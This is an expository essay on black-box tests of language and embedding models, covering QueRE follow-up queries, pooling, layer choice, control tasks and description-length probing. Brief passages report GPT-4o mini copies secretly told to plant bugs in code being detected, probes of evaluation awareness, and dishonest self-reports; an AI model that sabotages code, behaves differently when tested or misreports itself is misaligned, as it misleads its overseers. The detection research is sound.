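OpenAI's guide to embeddings lists no chat models, so a tester who wants a vector from a chat model has to build it from the model's answers. *Eliciting Black-Box Representations from LLMs through Self-Queries* (Sam and Finzi, 2024) proposed using the probabilities of a model's answers to a set of questions as a representation. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025) developed this idea into a method called QueRE.

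They give the model a question *x* and record its answer *a*. They then ask about 50 yes-or-no follow-up questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" Coordinate *j* of the vector is

*z*ⱼ = P("yes" | *x*, *a*, *q*ⱼ),

the probability that the model would say "yes" to follow-up question *q*ⱼ, given the original question and answer. GPT-4 wrote 40 of the follow-up questions. The researchers also added a few measures of the model's confidence, then trained a linear readout on labelled examples to predict whether the original answer was right.

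On school mathematics problems, the readout predicted GPT-4o mini's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.73, while the best of the other methods tested reached 0.55. In another experiment, the researchers secretly instructed some copies of GPT-4o mini to put bugs in their code, and a readout on the follow-up answers distinguished these copies from the others every time.

More surprisingly, the method often beat readouts trained on activations from open models. When the researchers trained readouts for Llama 3 70B on one set of factual questions and tested them on another, the readout using follow-up answers had an AUROC of 0.90, and the one using activations had 0.49. Two differences could explain this even if the answers contain no more information than the network. The readout using answers has some 50 weights, so it is less likely than one with thousands to learn quirks of its training questions.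 The model also does new computation for every follow-up question, whereas the activation readout saw only a single vector from the end of the text.

If an API doesn't return probabilities, the tester can ask each question *k* times and use the share of "yes" answers. In a simulation with GPT-3.5, this lowered the AUROC by less than two points. But it is expensive, because with 50 questions and *k* = 10, each scenario requires 500 replies, and the 37,092 ETHICS scenarios would require about 18.5 million. Ten replies also give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of 0.16 when the true probability is one half.

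Sam and colleagues didn't test pleasantness, but a tester could adapt their method by sending each toothbrush scenario with questions such as "Would most people enjoy this?" and "Does anyone get hurt?" The tester could run PCA on the resulting vectors, but they would differ from embeddings in several important ways.

The tester decides what each coordinate means by choosing the questions. If all 50 questions are about enjoyment and pain, pleasantness will almost certainly be the first component, because the tester has put it into every coordinate. A more varied set would make the result more informative, but the result would still depend on which questions were chosen. The tester doesn't choose an embedding's coordinates this way, so finding pleasantness there is more informative.

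The vector also reflects how a chat model behaves when questioned. The model may refuse to answer, or its developers may have trained it to describe itself in a certain way. Answers to questions such as "Are your responses free from bias?" are especially likely to be affected. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the model represents. It may not matter for predicting mistakes, since even a dishonest answer can be a useful clue, and Sam and colleagues say they treat the answers purely as inputs to a predictor and don't try to interpret them.

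PCA would also have a problem if a model says "yes" more readily to some texts than to others. All the coordinates would rise and fall together, and the first component could easily measure this agreeableness. The tester could help prevent this by writing half of the questions so that a pleasant scenario calls for "no". Agreeableness would still push every coordinate the same way, but pleasantness would push the two halves in opposite directions, so the tester could tell them apart by the signs of the weights.

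## What does testing through embeddings gain and lose against probing activations?

Testing output embeddings is an option for people who can't see a model's activations, but it would still have some advantages over probing activations even if every company published its weights.

### The case for the output vector

The main advantage of testing through embeddings is that more people can do it. Anyone with a customer account, including journalists, regulators and outside researchers, can test OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large this way, while only OpenAI or people it selects can probe the model's activations.

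The same procedure also works for every vendor. Vectors from two companies' models can't be compared directly, but a tester can send both models the same scenarios, fit a one-component readout to each set of embeddings, and compare the accuracies. With activations, the tester first has to decide which layer of a 24-layer model to compare with which layer of a 64-layer one, and there may be no good way to choose.

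Embedding all of ETHICS Utilitarianism costs very little. With its Hard Test set included, the dataset has 22,818 pairs, or 45,636 scenarios, which is about 1.37 million tokens at the earlier assumption of 30 tokens per scenario. The prices below come from OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-large* and *text-embedding-3-small*, its page for ada-002, Voyage AI's *Pricing*, and Cloudflare's *bge-base-en-v1.5*, which describes an open model that Cloudflare runs for customers.

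| Model | Price per million tokens | Cost of all 22,818 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | $0.13 | 18 cents |
| voyage-4-large | $0.12 | 16 cents |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | $0.10 | 14 cents |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | $0.067 | 9 cents |
| voyage-4 | $0.06 | 8 cents |
| text-embedding-3-small | $0.02 | 3 cents |

The two Voyage models would be free to use, because Voyage AI gives each account 200 million free tokens. Even if the scenarios averaged 100 tokens, the most expensive model would cost only 59 cents. On OpenAI's free tier, which allows 40,000 tokens a minute, text-embedding-3-small would take about 35 minutes. The tester would have to put many scenarios in each request, because that tier allows only 2,000 requests a day.

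*What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports using about 1,080 hours on a high-end graphics processor to study activations. That total covers four concepts in seven open models at every layer, so it is much more than one comparable test would need, but the work grows quickly when a model has dozens of layers to read.

Having many layers also makes it more likely that some readout will score well by chance. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so two pooling methods give 64 possible readouts. If all 64 were no better than chance (50%) and their errors were independent, the best score would still average about 56% on 400 test questions. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar, but it can matter when scores are low.

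For example, *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) measured how well the activations of 11 models distinguish prompts that test an AI model from prompts in ordinary use, and reported the AUROC of each model's best layer. Manek chose that layer using the same 400 items used to compute its score. The best of Gemma 2 27B's 46 layers scored 0.586. The best of 46 independent, uninformative layers would score about 0.56 by chance.

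An embedding service returns one vector per text, so a researcher cannot pick the layer that gives the best result. This removes a large source of accidental success, but the researcher can still choose among many prompts, components and models, as with the 140 combinations in the wellbeing study.

The output vector is also what customers use. If a recruiter's software ranks job applicants by embeddings, a direction that mixes job prestige with nationality can affect the ranking. A mixture that appeared only in layer 13 would have no effect if later layers removed it. The final vector is therefore the right thing to test when auditing the software, even for an auditor who has access to the activations.

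### One layer, chosen by the vendor

Output embeddings are convenient to test, but they don't let the tester look at any other layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used vectors from every layer of several open models as embeddings on 32 tasks from the MTEB benchmark. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network. Skean and colleagues think the last layer can become too specialised in the model's training task, such as predicting the next word, while the middle layers discard noise but keep more of the general meaning.

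Those figures probably overstate the loss for a commercial embedding model. Picking the best of many layers for each task gives the intermediate layers an advantage over the single final layer. More importantly, three of the model families in the study, Pythia, Llama 3 and Mamba, were trained to predict text, which doesn't require the final layer to summarize it well. Contrastive training directly adjusts the vector that the vendor sells. However, Skean and colleagues also tested LLM2Vec, a family of language models adapted to produce embeddings, and they report the same pattern across all their architectures, so some of the loss may remain.

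They also measure how evenly a layer spreads its variation over different directions, which matters for PCA. Put one embedding in each row of a table **Z**, and let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of **ZZ**ᵀ. The entropy is then

S = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ.

If the embeddings have mean zero, each *p*ᵢ is the share of variance along one principal component, and e^S is roughly the number of directions with a substantial share. For example, if half of the variance lies along one direction and a quarter along each of two others, e^S is 2.8. A layer with low entropy has a few dominant components, while in a layer with high entropy, many components have similar shares and their order may be unstable. A tester can calculate the entropy from API embeddings without labels, but can't switch to a layer where the property is more prominent.

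For some properties, moving would not help. Abdelwahab and colleagues had GPT-4o write pairs of sentences with matching structures, where only one expressed a given concept. For ambition, one example was "I aim to reach a million followers this year". They then trained linear readouts on the last token's activations, either on the full vector or on 40 principal components:

| Model | Layer 15, full vector | Final layer, full vector | Layer 15, 40 components | Final layer, 40 components |
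|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 91% | 92% | 78% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 90% | 80% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 89% | 89% | 78% | 80% |

With the full vector, the final layer scored within a point of layer 15. With 40 components, it scored higher than layer 15 in all three models, so ambition was, if anything, more prominent in the final layer. The result comes from ordinary language models and covers one concept in short texts, but pleasantness in short scenarios seems a fairly similar case.

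Seeing only the final layer is a bigger problem when comparing models of different sizes. In Qwen 2.5, Manek found the best layer 96% to 97% of the way through the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but only 2% to 3% of the way through those with 14 and 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it was 89% and 98% of the way through the two smaller models and 30% through the largest. The two Llama 3.2 models had their best layers near the middle. The final layer is therefore close to the best layer in the small Qwen models but far from it in the large ones. If results from output embeddings change with model size, the change could reflect where a property is easiest to read as well as how well the model represents it.

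But the Qwen result also shows how a choice of layers can mislead. The 14-billion-parameter model has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.021 means the first one. Manek read the activations before that layer's attention step, when no token's vector reflects any other token. Averaged over a prompt, such vectors can show which words appear and how often, but not what they mean together. Manek suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly and make it available earlier. For this model, a simpler explanation is that test prompts and ordinary prompts use different vocabulary.

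### What pooling removes

Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the token vectors of Llama-3-8B before its first layer. A readout on these averages detected ambition with 87% accuracy, although the model had not yet processed the words in context. On short texts, averaging also worked better than using the last token's vector in most layers. Averaging seems harmless here because a sentence or two about ambition contains little else.

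In longer texts, however, averaging the vectors hid where the concept appeared. The researchers generated 50 stories for each concept, each with 32 sentences, only two of which expressed the concept. On average across the stories, the readout on each word's own vector rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell again afterwards. This rise and fall disappeared when they used the running average of all the vectors so far.

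The earlier model of accuracy explains roughly how fast a property fades. Suppose that a text has *m* sentences, only one of them shows the property, and pooling gives each sentence equal weight. The property's contribution shrinks from |**μ**| to |**μ**|/*m*. If the noise is independent from sentence to sentence, it shrinks too, but only from σ to σ/√*m*. The accuracy becomes

accuracy = Φ(|**μ**| / (σ√*m*)).

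A readout that is right on 90% of single-sentence pairs has |**μ**|/σ ≈ 1.28. Its accuracy falls to Φ(0.32), or 63%, in texts of 16 sentences.

Contrast pairs can hide this problem. If two long texts share 15 sentences word for word and differ in the sixteenth, subtracting their embeddings cancels most of what they share, so the readout may still rank them correctly. But it would do much worse on unrelated texts of the same length. Anyone who plans to use a readout on long documents should therefore test it on long documents that differ in other ways too.

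A tester can recover some detail by sending a story in pieces. Embedding each sentence separately prevents the others from diluting it, but removes its context. Embedding the first sentence, then the first two, and so on keeps the context, but a model that averages its tokens will still dilute each new sentence. For 32 sentences of 20 tokens, this second method uses 10,560 tokens instead of 640, which still costs a fraction of a cent.

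No such method gives access to a chat model's internal states while it writes an answer. The tester can send the finished answer to an embedding model, but the resulting vector describes how the embedding model represents the text. Abdelwahab and colleagues raise a similar objection to using a chatbot to label another model's text. The labels depend on what the text says, so they could miss an attempt to mislead by the model that wrote it.

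Some of the most systematic evidence on pooling comes from models of DNA. In *Frozen but Not Always Accessible*, Datta, Shatabda and Rahman (2026) trained small classifiers on pooled vectors from unchanged models and compared their scores with those of fine-tuned models. On promoters, stretches of DNA that help switch genes on, the pooled vectors gave 95% to 100% of the fine-tuned score, depending on the model. On splice sites, the exact points where a cell cuts and rejoins a gene's message, they gave only 60% to 88%. A model can often recognise a promoter from the overall composition of the sequence, but recognising a splice site depends on a few letters in the right place.

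Datta and colleagues then checked whether a better readout could close the gap. They tried up to six pooling methods, each with logistic regression and with a small neural network. For two models, a method other than averaging did best on 13 and 14 of the 18 tasks, while for the other two, averaging did best on almost all of them. But even the best combinations scored far lower on splice sites than on promoters, and some of the wins meant very little, since the top two combinations on one splice task differed by only 0.0003.

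Changing the layer helped only slightly. On a splice task with one of the larger models, layer 20 had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.527, compared with about 0.52 for the final layer. Fine-tuning a different model, DNABERT-2, raised its splice score from 49.6 to 95.3. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to compute something new, so not all of that gain came from information that pooling had hidden.

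The DNA results resemble those on text embeddings, though this is only an analogy because DNA isn't language. The mood of a short scenario is like a promoter, since many words contribute to it. A single number or the word "not" is more like a splice site.

Some services let users choose the pooling method. Cloudflare offers two for bge-base-en-v1.5, the average over tokens and the vector at a special token, and warns that their embeddings aren't compatible with each other. Running the same test with each setting would be an easy way to measure how much a result depends on pooling.

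### Does the model need what it encodes?

A property can be easy to read from a vector even if the model never needed it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They built a training set in which the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help the network choose an answer. They then trained a small classifier on other sentences, in both the past and the present, and it could still predict tense from the network's sentence vectors.

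For one type of network, the classifier was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% when the network had trained on the same amount of ordinary data, with mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50%. Results were similar for whether the subject and object were singular or plural.

Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which earlier training on other text had already shaped. In a separate comparison on the full training data, Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random vectors, and accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for the same type of network. But that is still above chance, and in synthetic tests they found that networks could encode a feature even when it was random noise with respect to the task.

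These experiments used one pooled vector per sentence, so their results apply quite directly to embeddings. ada-002 could still represent pleasantness because it learned to predict text, even if representing it didn't help with the later training on similarity.

Intervening inside a model gives better evidence about use. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, trained linear readouts for concepts such as toxicity on activations from Gemma-2-2B. They replaced part of each layer's computation with a close approximation built from many small features, only a few of which are active for any one prompt. They then traced which features raised the toxicity score and which raised the probability of the model's next word, and switched off different groups:

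| Features switched off | Toxicity score | Prompts where the next word changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% |
| Those traced only from the toxicity score | 41.3 | 0% |
| Those traced only from the next word | 101.8 | 100% |
| Those in both traces | 36.5 | 38% |

Removing the toxicity-only features cut the score by 60% but didn't change any of the next words. For example, if a prompt quotes an abusive message from a harassment report and the model continues with "removed", the model can represent the abuse clearly even though that representation has little to do with choosing the word.

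Palit and colleagues conclude that the circuits for representing a concept and for producing output are separate, which is too strong. By construction, the first two groups leave out every feature that matters to both. Removing those shared features reduced the toxicity score the most and changed 38% of next words, so the two processes overlap. The separation was also weaker for truthfulness, where removing the readout-only features lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed 25% of next words. In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing them left the truthfulness score almost unchanged, so they don't seem to have affected the readout in that case. Even when the next word stays the same, the rest of the paragraph may still differ.

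The toxicity result still supports the narrower conclusion that a readout can depend heavily on features that barely affect what the model does next. Manek's comparison of activations with answers is consistent with this. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the best layer distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.79, but the model was right only 47.5% of the time when asked directly. This is also a reason to read vectors instead of relying on a model's answers, which may not express information that the vectors contain.

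### Deleting a direction and ranking again

The user of an embedding service can't switch off features inside the model, but can edit the vectors it returns. Many programs use embeddings only by comparing them, so the user can test whether a feature affects those comparisons. For example, a tester can remove the pleasantness direction from every embedding and check whether the order of search results changes.

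If **u** is the direction, scaled to length one, deletion turns an embedding *e* into

*e*′ = *e* − (**u** · *e*)**u**.

Every text now has a score of zero along **u**, and the part of each embedding at right angles to **u** is unchanged. If the tester standardised the embeddings before fitting the readout, they have to divide each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate to get the direction in the original embeddings.

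For a query **q** and a document **d** with length-one embeddings, write *q*ᵤ and *d*ᵤ for their scores along **u**. After deletion, their cosine similarity is

cos(**q**′, **d**′) = (**q** · **d** − *q*ᵤ*d*ᵤ) / √((1 − *q*ᵤ²)(1 − *d*ᵤ²)).

The term *q*ᵤ*d*ᵤ is what pleasantness contributed to the match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone searches for toothbrush reviews and the query has a score of 0.2 along **u**:

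| Review | Score along **u** | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft bristles | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sore gums | −0.2 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The soft-bristle review came first only because the query leaned slightly towards the pleasant end. With that direction gone, the painful review matches better.

Deleting any high-variance direction will probably reorder some results, so the test needs a control. A random direction is too weak a control, because it accounts for only 1/1,536 of the squared length of a 1,536-number embedding on average. The second or third principal component is fairer, since these also have high variance. Comparing different kinds of query also helps. If **u** tracks pleasantness, deleting it should reorder the results for "a purchase I enjoyed" much more than the results for "electric toothbrush".

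If the rankings barely change after the deletion, the search may not depend on pleasantness, or other directions may still encode it. Other directions plausibly encode it in ada-002, because a readout with 300 components ranked scenarios better than the first component alone. The tester can check by fitting a new readout to the embeddings after the deletion. If it still predicts pleasantness well, the deletion was incomplete, and the unchanged rankings are little evidence of whether the search uses pleasantness.

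A clear change shows that the ranking program relies on the direction, but it doesn't show that the model's own layers relied on it. A company that wants to know whether its search engine favours cheerful reviews only needs to know about the ranking program.

| Question | Suitable method | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Can a simple readout find pleasantness in a closed embedding model? | Embedding-only test | Embeddings |
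| In which vendor's embeddings is pleasantness most prominent? | The same embedding-only test on each model | Embeddings |
| Does a search program rely on pleasantness when ranking texts? | Delete the direction and compare rankings | Embeddings and the ranking rule |
| At which layer does pleasantness become easy to read? | Activation probing at every layer | Activations |
| Where in a long story does the mood change? | Activation probing at every word, or embeddings of separate passages as a rough substitute | Activations, or embeddings |
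| What does a chat model represent while it writes an answer? | Activation probing during generation | Activations |
| Does the model rely on pleasantness to produce its output? | Remove the information from the activations and rerun the model | Ability to change activations |
| Will a chat model say which situation is more pleasant? | Ask it | Text answers |

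## Could the readout itself be producing the result?

A linear readout with enough weights can fit even labels assigned by coin toss. Before concluding that the model represents pleasantness, a tester has to work out how much of the score the readout could have produced on its own.

### How many labellings can a hyperplane fit?

A readout with a threshold cuts the embedding space in two along a hyperplane, the many-dimensional equivalent of a straight line across a page. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many ways of labelling *N* points such a cut can reproduce. He assumed points in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points in a plane lying on one line. If the readout has *d* adjustable numbers, including the threshold, the count is

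L(*N*, *d*) = 2 × [ sum of (*N* − 1 choose *k*) for *k* = 0 to *d* − 1 ].

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines the proof, which adds the points one at a time. Each labelling that worked for the old points still works with at least one label on the new point. It works with both labels if a hyperplane that fits the old points can also pass through the new one, because tilting it slightly can then put the new point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a point removes one adjustable number, so L(*N* + 1, *d*) = L(*N*, *d*) + L(*N*, *d* − 1).

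A line in a plane has three adjustable numbers. It can reproduce all 8 two-class labellings of three points, but only 14 of the 16 labellings of four. For the corners of a square, the two it can't reproduce are those in which opposite corners match and adjacent corners differ. With six points, a line can reproduce 32 of the 64 labellings, or half.

An ada-002 embedding has 1,536 coordinates, so a full readout has 1,537 adjustable numbers. The fraction of the 2^*N* possible labellings of *N* points that a hyperplane can reproduce equals the chance of getting at most 1,536 heads in *N* − 1 coin tosses. For up to 1,537 points this is certain, so a hyperplane can reproduce any labelling. At 3,074 points it can reproduce half of them. The fraction falls sharply around that point, from about 99% at 2,950 points to about 1% at 3,200.

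Real embeddings may not be in general position, and *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that the count is then lower. For example, when pairs share scenarios, as in A–B, B–C and A–C, the third pair's embedding difference is the sum of the other two. A readout without a threshold that ranks A above B and B above C must rank A above C, so it can't fit a coin-toss label that puts C above A.

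The 13,738 training pairs of ETHICS Utilitarianism are far too many for a perfect fit to random labels. But a readout can still fit them better than chance. If least squares fits *k* weights to *N* coin-toss labels, its expected accuracy on those same pairs is roughly

Φ(√(*h* / (1 − *h*))), where *h* = *k*/*N*.

| Weights | Accuracy on 1,000 coin-toss labels | Accuracy on 13,738 coin-toss labels |
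|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 50% |
| 10 | 54% | 51% |
| 300 | 74% | 56% |
| 1,536 | 100% | 64% |

So 300 weights can get 74% on a thousand meaningless labels, which happens to be the score that made ada-002 look impressive.

The one-component readout has almost no capacity to produce 73.9% by fitting, because the labels determine only its sign and threshold. With *d* = 2, Cover's formula gives 2*N* labellings, or 27,476 for the ETHICS training set, compared with roughly 2^6,900 for a full readout. If the tester also fixes the threshold at zero, only two labellings are possible, one for each sign.

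### What held-out pairs rule out

The simplest check is to score the readout on pairs not used to fit it. Every entry in the table above would fall to about 50% on new pairs. Freire and colleagues reported accuracy on a separate test set, so this kind of overfitting does not explain their 73.9% or the 81.84% they got with 300 components.

A perfect score on the training pairs is weak evidence of what the model represents. Cover also asked when the training labels determine the label of a new point. With 1,536 or fewer training pairs in general position, they never do, because hyperplanes that fit all the training labels can put the new pair on either side. He set aside the ways in which real data help, such as points of the same class clustering together, which is what a held-out test checks for.

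The test works only if the answers for the held-out pairs can't be worked out from the training pairs. If A–B and B–C are in the training set and A–C is in the test set, a readout that has memorised the first two gets the third right by arithmetic. The tester should therefore put each group of related scenarios entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.

Testing on held-out data also leaves a subtler problem. An embedding may encode which words a text contains, and a readout with 1,536 weights and thousands of labels could learn from those labels which words are pleasant, counting "soft" for a scenario and "hurt" against it. It would then do well on new scenarios that use the same words, even though the information about pleasantness came from the labels rather than the embeddings.

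### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a readout can learn in this way. They studied ELMo, an older language model that gives each word a vector depending on its context, and trained readouts to predict each word's part of speech from its vector, using 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a readout can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

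Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For a linear readout on ELMo's first layer, it was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, which is little reason to use it, and its selectivity was much lower, at 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 points.

| Vectors | Readout | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
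|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | Neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

Even the linear readout could memorise a lot. Limiting it to rank 10, which makes all its decisions depend on just ten numbers, lowered its score by 0.2 points on the real task and 7.2 on the control. Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

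Control tasks are easy to misapply to scenarios. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs". With word vectors, a word seen in training comes up again in testing, so a readout can score well by memorising the word's random tag. A scenario normally appears only once. If each scenario pair gets its own coin toss, nothing carries over from training to testing, so every readout scores about 50% on the control task and selectivity is just accuracy minus 50 points.

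A useful control for embeddings needs a rule that is arbitrary but consistent. One option is to give every word a random number, average the numbers in each scenario, and label the scenario with the higher average the winner. A readout with 1,536 weights may learn a fair amount of this rule, and its score shows how much it can learn from words and labels alone. A readout with one fixed direction should stay near 50%.

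*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to another kind of repetition. Its readouts predict which of a model's internal states, taken from different points in its written reasoning, will let it solve a task. Earlier states succeed more often, so a readout could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 readouts outperformed the second control, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. A readout trained on embeddings of single scenarios could similarly rely on topic. Matched pairs have less need of controls for topic, since the two scenarios in a pair usually share one.

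Critics have doubted that selectivity isolates the readout's contribution. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make an unnatural task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task a word always gets the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method scored 74.48% on the random tags, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. Its explanation is that a representation can contain what the control task requires even when the tags are random. A vector that identifies the word makes random tags easy to predict with any readout.

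Control scores seem to depend on the vectors as well as the readout, because Hewitt and Liang found that the same linear readout had different control scores on different vectors. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to distrust a high score, but it doesn't establish that the readout produced that score.

### Charging the readout for its weights

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a cost in bits. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have the embeddings but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to him as briefly as possible. She can send a readout, then use its predictions to shorten the message. The total cost is

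bits to describe the readout − Σᵢ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ),

where *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) is the probability that the readout gives to the correct label. A complicated readout may predict better, but Alice has to pay for it.

The online version avoids sending the weights. Alice sends a small first block of labels uncompressed. She and the receiver both fit the same readout to that block, use it to compress the next one, then refit on everything sent so far, repeating this until all the labels are sent. Voita and Titov used blocks ending at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and eventually 100% of the data. If there is a strong pattern, the readout learns it from a few examples and all the later blocks take few bits to send, whereas a readout that has to memorise keeps needing many bits for much longer.

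They repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a neural network that had two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the network was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so selectivity would be negative, but the random tags still took 75% more bits. At layer 1, the accuracies were less than six points apart, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits.

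In a rough version of this calculation for pleasantness, Alice needs 13,738 bits to send 13,738 labels without a readout. If a readout is right 73.9% of the time and each of its answers is assigned that probability of being right, she needs 0.83 bits per label, or about 11,380 in total. Bob can run PCA himself because it needs no labels, so the only parts of the readout Alice has to send are the sign and threshold. A common approximation uses ½ log₂ *N* bits per fitted number, here about 7, which brings the total to about 11,390 bits.

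At 81.84% accuracy, encoding the labels takes only about 9,390 bits, but the 300 weights add about 2,060, for a total of 11,450. The gain of almost eight points roughly offsets the bits added by the extra weights. A full readout with 1,536 weights would have to be more than 99% accurate to offset its weights. The approximation counts too many bits for weights that hardly matter, and a tester with the stored embeddings should compute the online code instead. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to treat the 300-component score as the real result and the one-component score as a weak approximation to it.

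### Shuffled labels and random directions

Abdelwahab and colleagues checked their readouts for ambition, envy and two other concepts by randomising the training data. In one version they scrambled the labels, and in another they scrambled the text that went into the model. On the original test set, accuracy then fell to around 50% in every layer of every model. They conclude that the readouts themselves were not learning the concepts.

 

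These controls are good at catching mistakes in the procedure, such as test answers leaking into training, but they can't distinguish a readout that finds a concept in the embeddings from one that learns the concept from its labels. A readout that had learned ambition entirely from its labels would also fall to 50% accuracy when the labels became meaningless, and any readout fails when its input is noise.

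Shuffling the training labels is even less informative for a one-component readout. PCA ignores labels, so shuffling them can change only the direction's sign. With the threshold at zero, ada-002's readout would score 73.9% on about half of the shuffles and 26.1% on the rest. These scores would average about 50%, which looks like chance performance, even though no single run would score near 50%.

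The properties a shuffle preserves also matter. When Abdelhalim and colleagues predicted ratings of word meanings, shuffled ratings gave the correlation of 0.30 mentioned earlier, but random numbers gave 0.01. The shuffle had kept the range and sparsity of the original ratings, which were partly predictable on their own. A tester who had tried only random numbers would have attributed the full correlation of 0.74 to the embeddings.

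For a single direction, the better baseline is random directions in the same embedding space. The tester draws 1,536 random weights, fits the sign on the training pairs, scores the test pairs, and repeats this a thousand times. If many random directions score as well as the first component, the first component isn't special.

Random directions won't all score 50%. A random weighted sum includes a little of every component, with high-variance components contributing the most. If the first component accounts for 10% of the variance between partners and ranks 73.9% of pairs correctly, and no other component helps, a random direction would score about 56% on average, and one in twenty would exceed 65%. The distribution of scores from random directions is therefore a fairer comparison than 50%.

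If the weights are open, the tester can also replace them with random ones and run the same test on the untrained network. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the untrained network kept ELMo's basic word vectors but had no training on context, and its accuracy was within a point of the trained layers' accuracy. Freire and colleagues could have run this check on DeBERTa, but nobody outside OpenAI can run it on ada-002. A partial substitute is to give every word a random vector of 1,536 numbers, average the vectors for each scenario, and apply the same readout to these averages, which contain information only about which words appear.

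### Accuracy against the number of components

Abdelwahab and colleagues' more convincing check was to make the readout smaller. They ran PCA on the sentences that had served as templates for their examples, not on the examples themselves, so the components could not have been tailored to ambition. In the final layer, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | 20 weights | 40 weights | 80 weights | Full vector |
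|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 73% | 84% | 88% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 82% | 86% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 75% | 80% | 85% | 89% |

The ambition dataset has about 8,300 training examples. By the earlier formula, 4,096 weights could fit coin-toss labels for them with 84% accuracy, while 40 weights could reach only 53%. Cutting Llama's readout from 4,096 weights to 40 therefore removed almost all of its capacity to memorise but lowered its accuracy by only eight points. Abdelwahab and colleagues still caution that the difference between a readout learning a concept and an embedding encoding it is a matter of degree.

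Plotting accuracy against the number of components is worth doing in any embedding-only test. A curve that starts high and soon levels off means that a few prominent directions encode the property. If the curve starts near 50% and climbs slowly, as with DeBERTa in the wellbeing study, the embeddings still contain the information, but finding it depends more on labels. Accuracy in that study generally varied most between templates with few components, so those measurements need the most repetition.

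### The best of 140 settings

Even a readout with almost no capacity to fit labels can score higher by luck if researchers try enough versions of it. The 73.9% was picked out as a standout from the wellbeing study's 140 one-component settings, and its standard error of about 0.6 points doesn't account for that selection. If all 140 settings had the same true accuracy and independent errors, the best result would be about 2.6 standard errors, or 1.7 points, too high, and the true figure would be nearer 72.2%.

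This is probably too pessimistic. All 140 settings share the same test pairs, so their errors are correlated, and their accuracies differ far too much to be repeated measurements of one number. A careful researcher might also have chosen the winning template and mode in advance, since they were the plainest available.

Selection can't explain why the score is above chance, because the best of 140 useless readouts would reach only about 52%. The comparison with BERT-large is much less certain. BERT-large's 74.6% has a standard error of 0.6 points, so if the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the gap runs from BERT-large being 2.4 points better to ada-002 being 1.0 better. Correcting for selection could only move this interval in BERT-large's favour. It is safe to say that ada-002 is within a few points of BERT-large, but the data don't establish a tie.

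In their work on DNA models, Datta and colleagues report the best result from a grid of readouts only to show how much the choice of readout matters. For a fair score, they hold out 10% of the training data, choose the readout that does best on it, and test that one. A one-component readout makes the choice even easier because it is barely fitted to the training pairs. The tester can compare settings on all 13,738 pairs, with a standard error of about 0.4 points, and use the test set only at the end.

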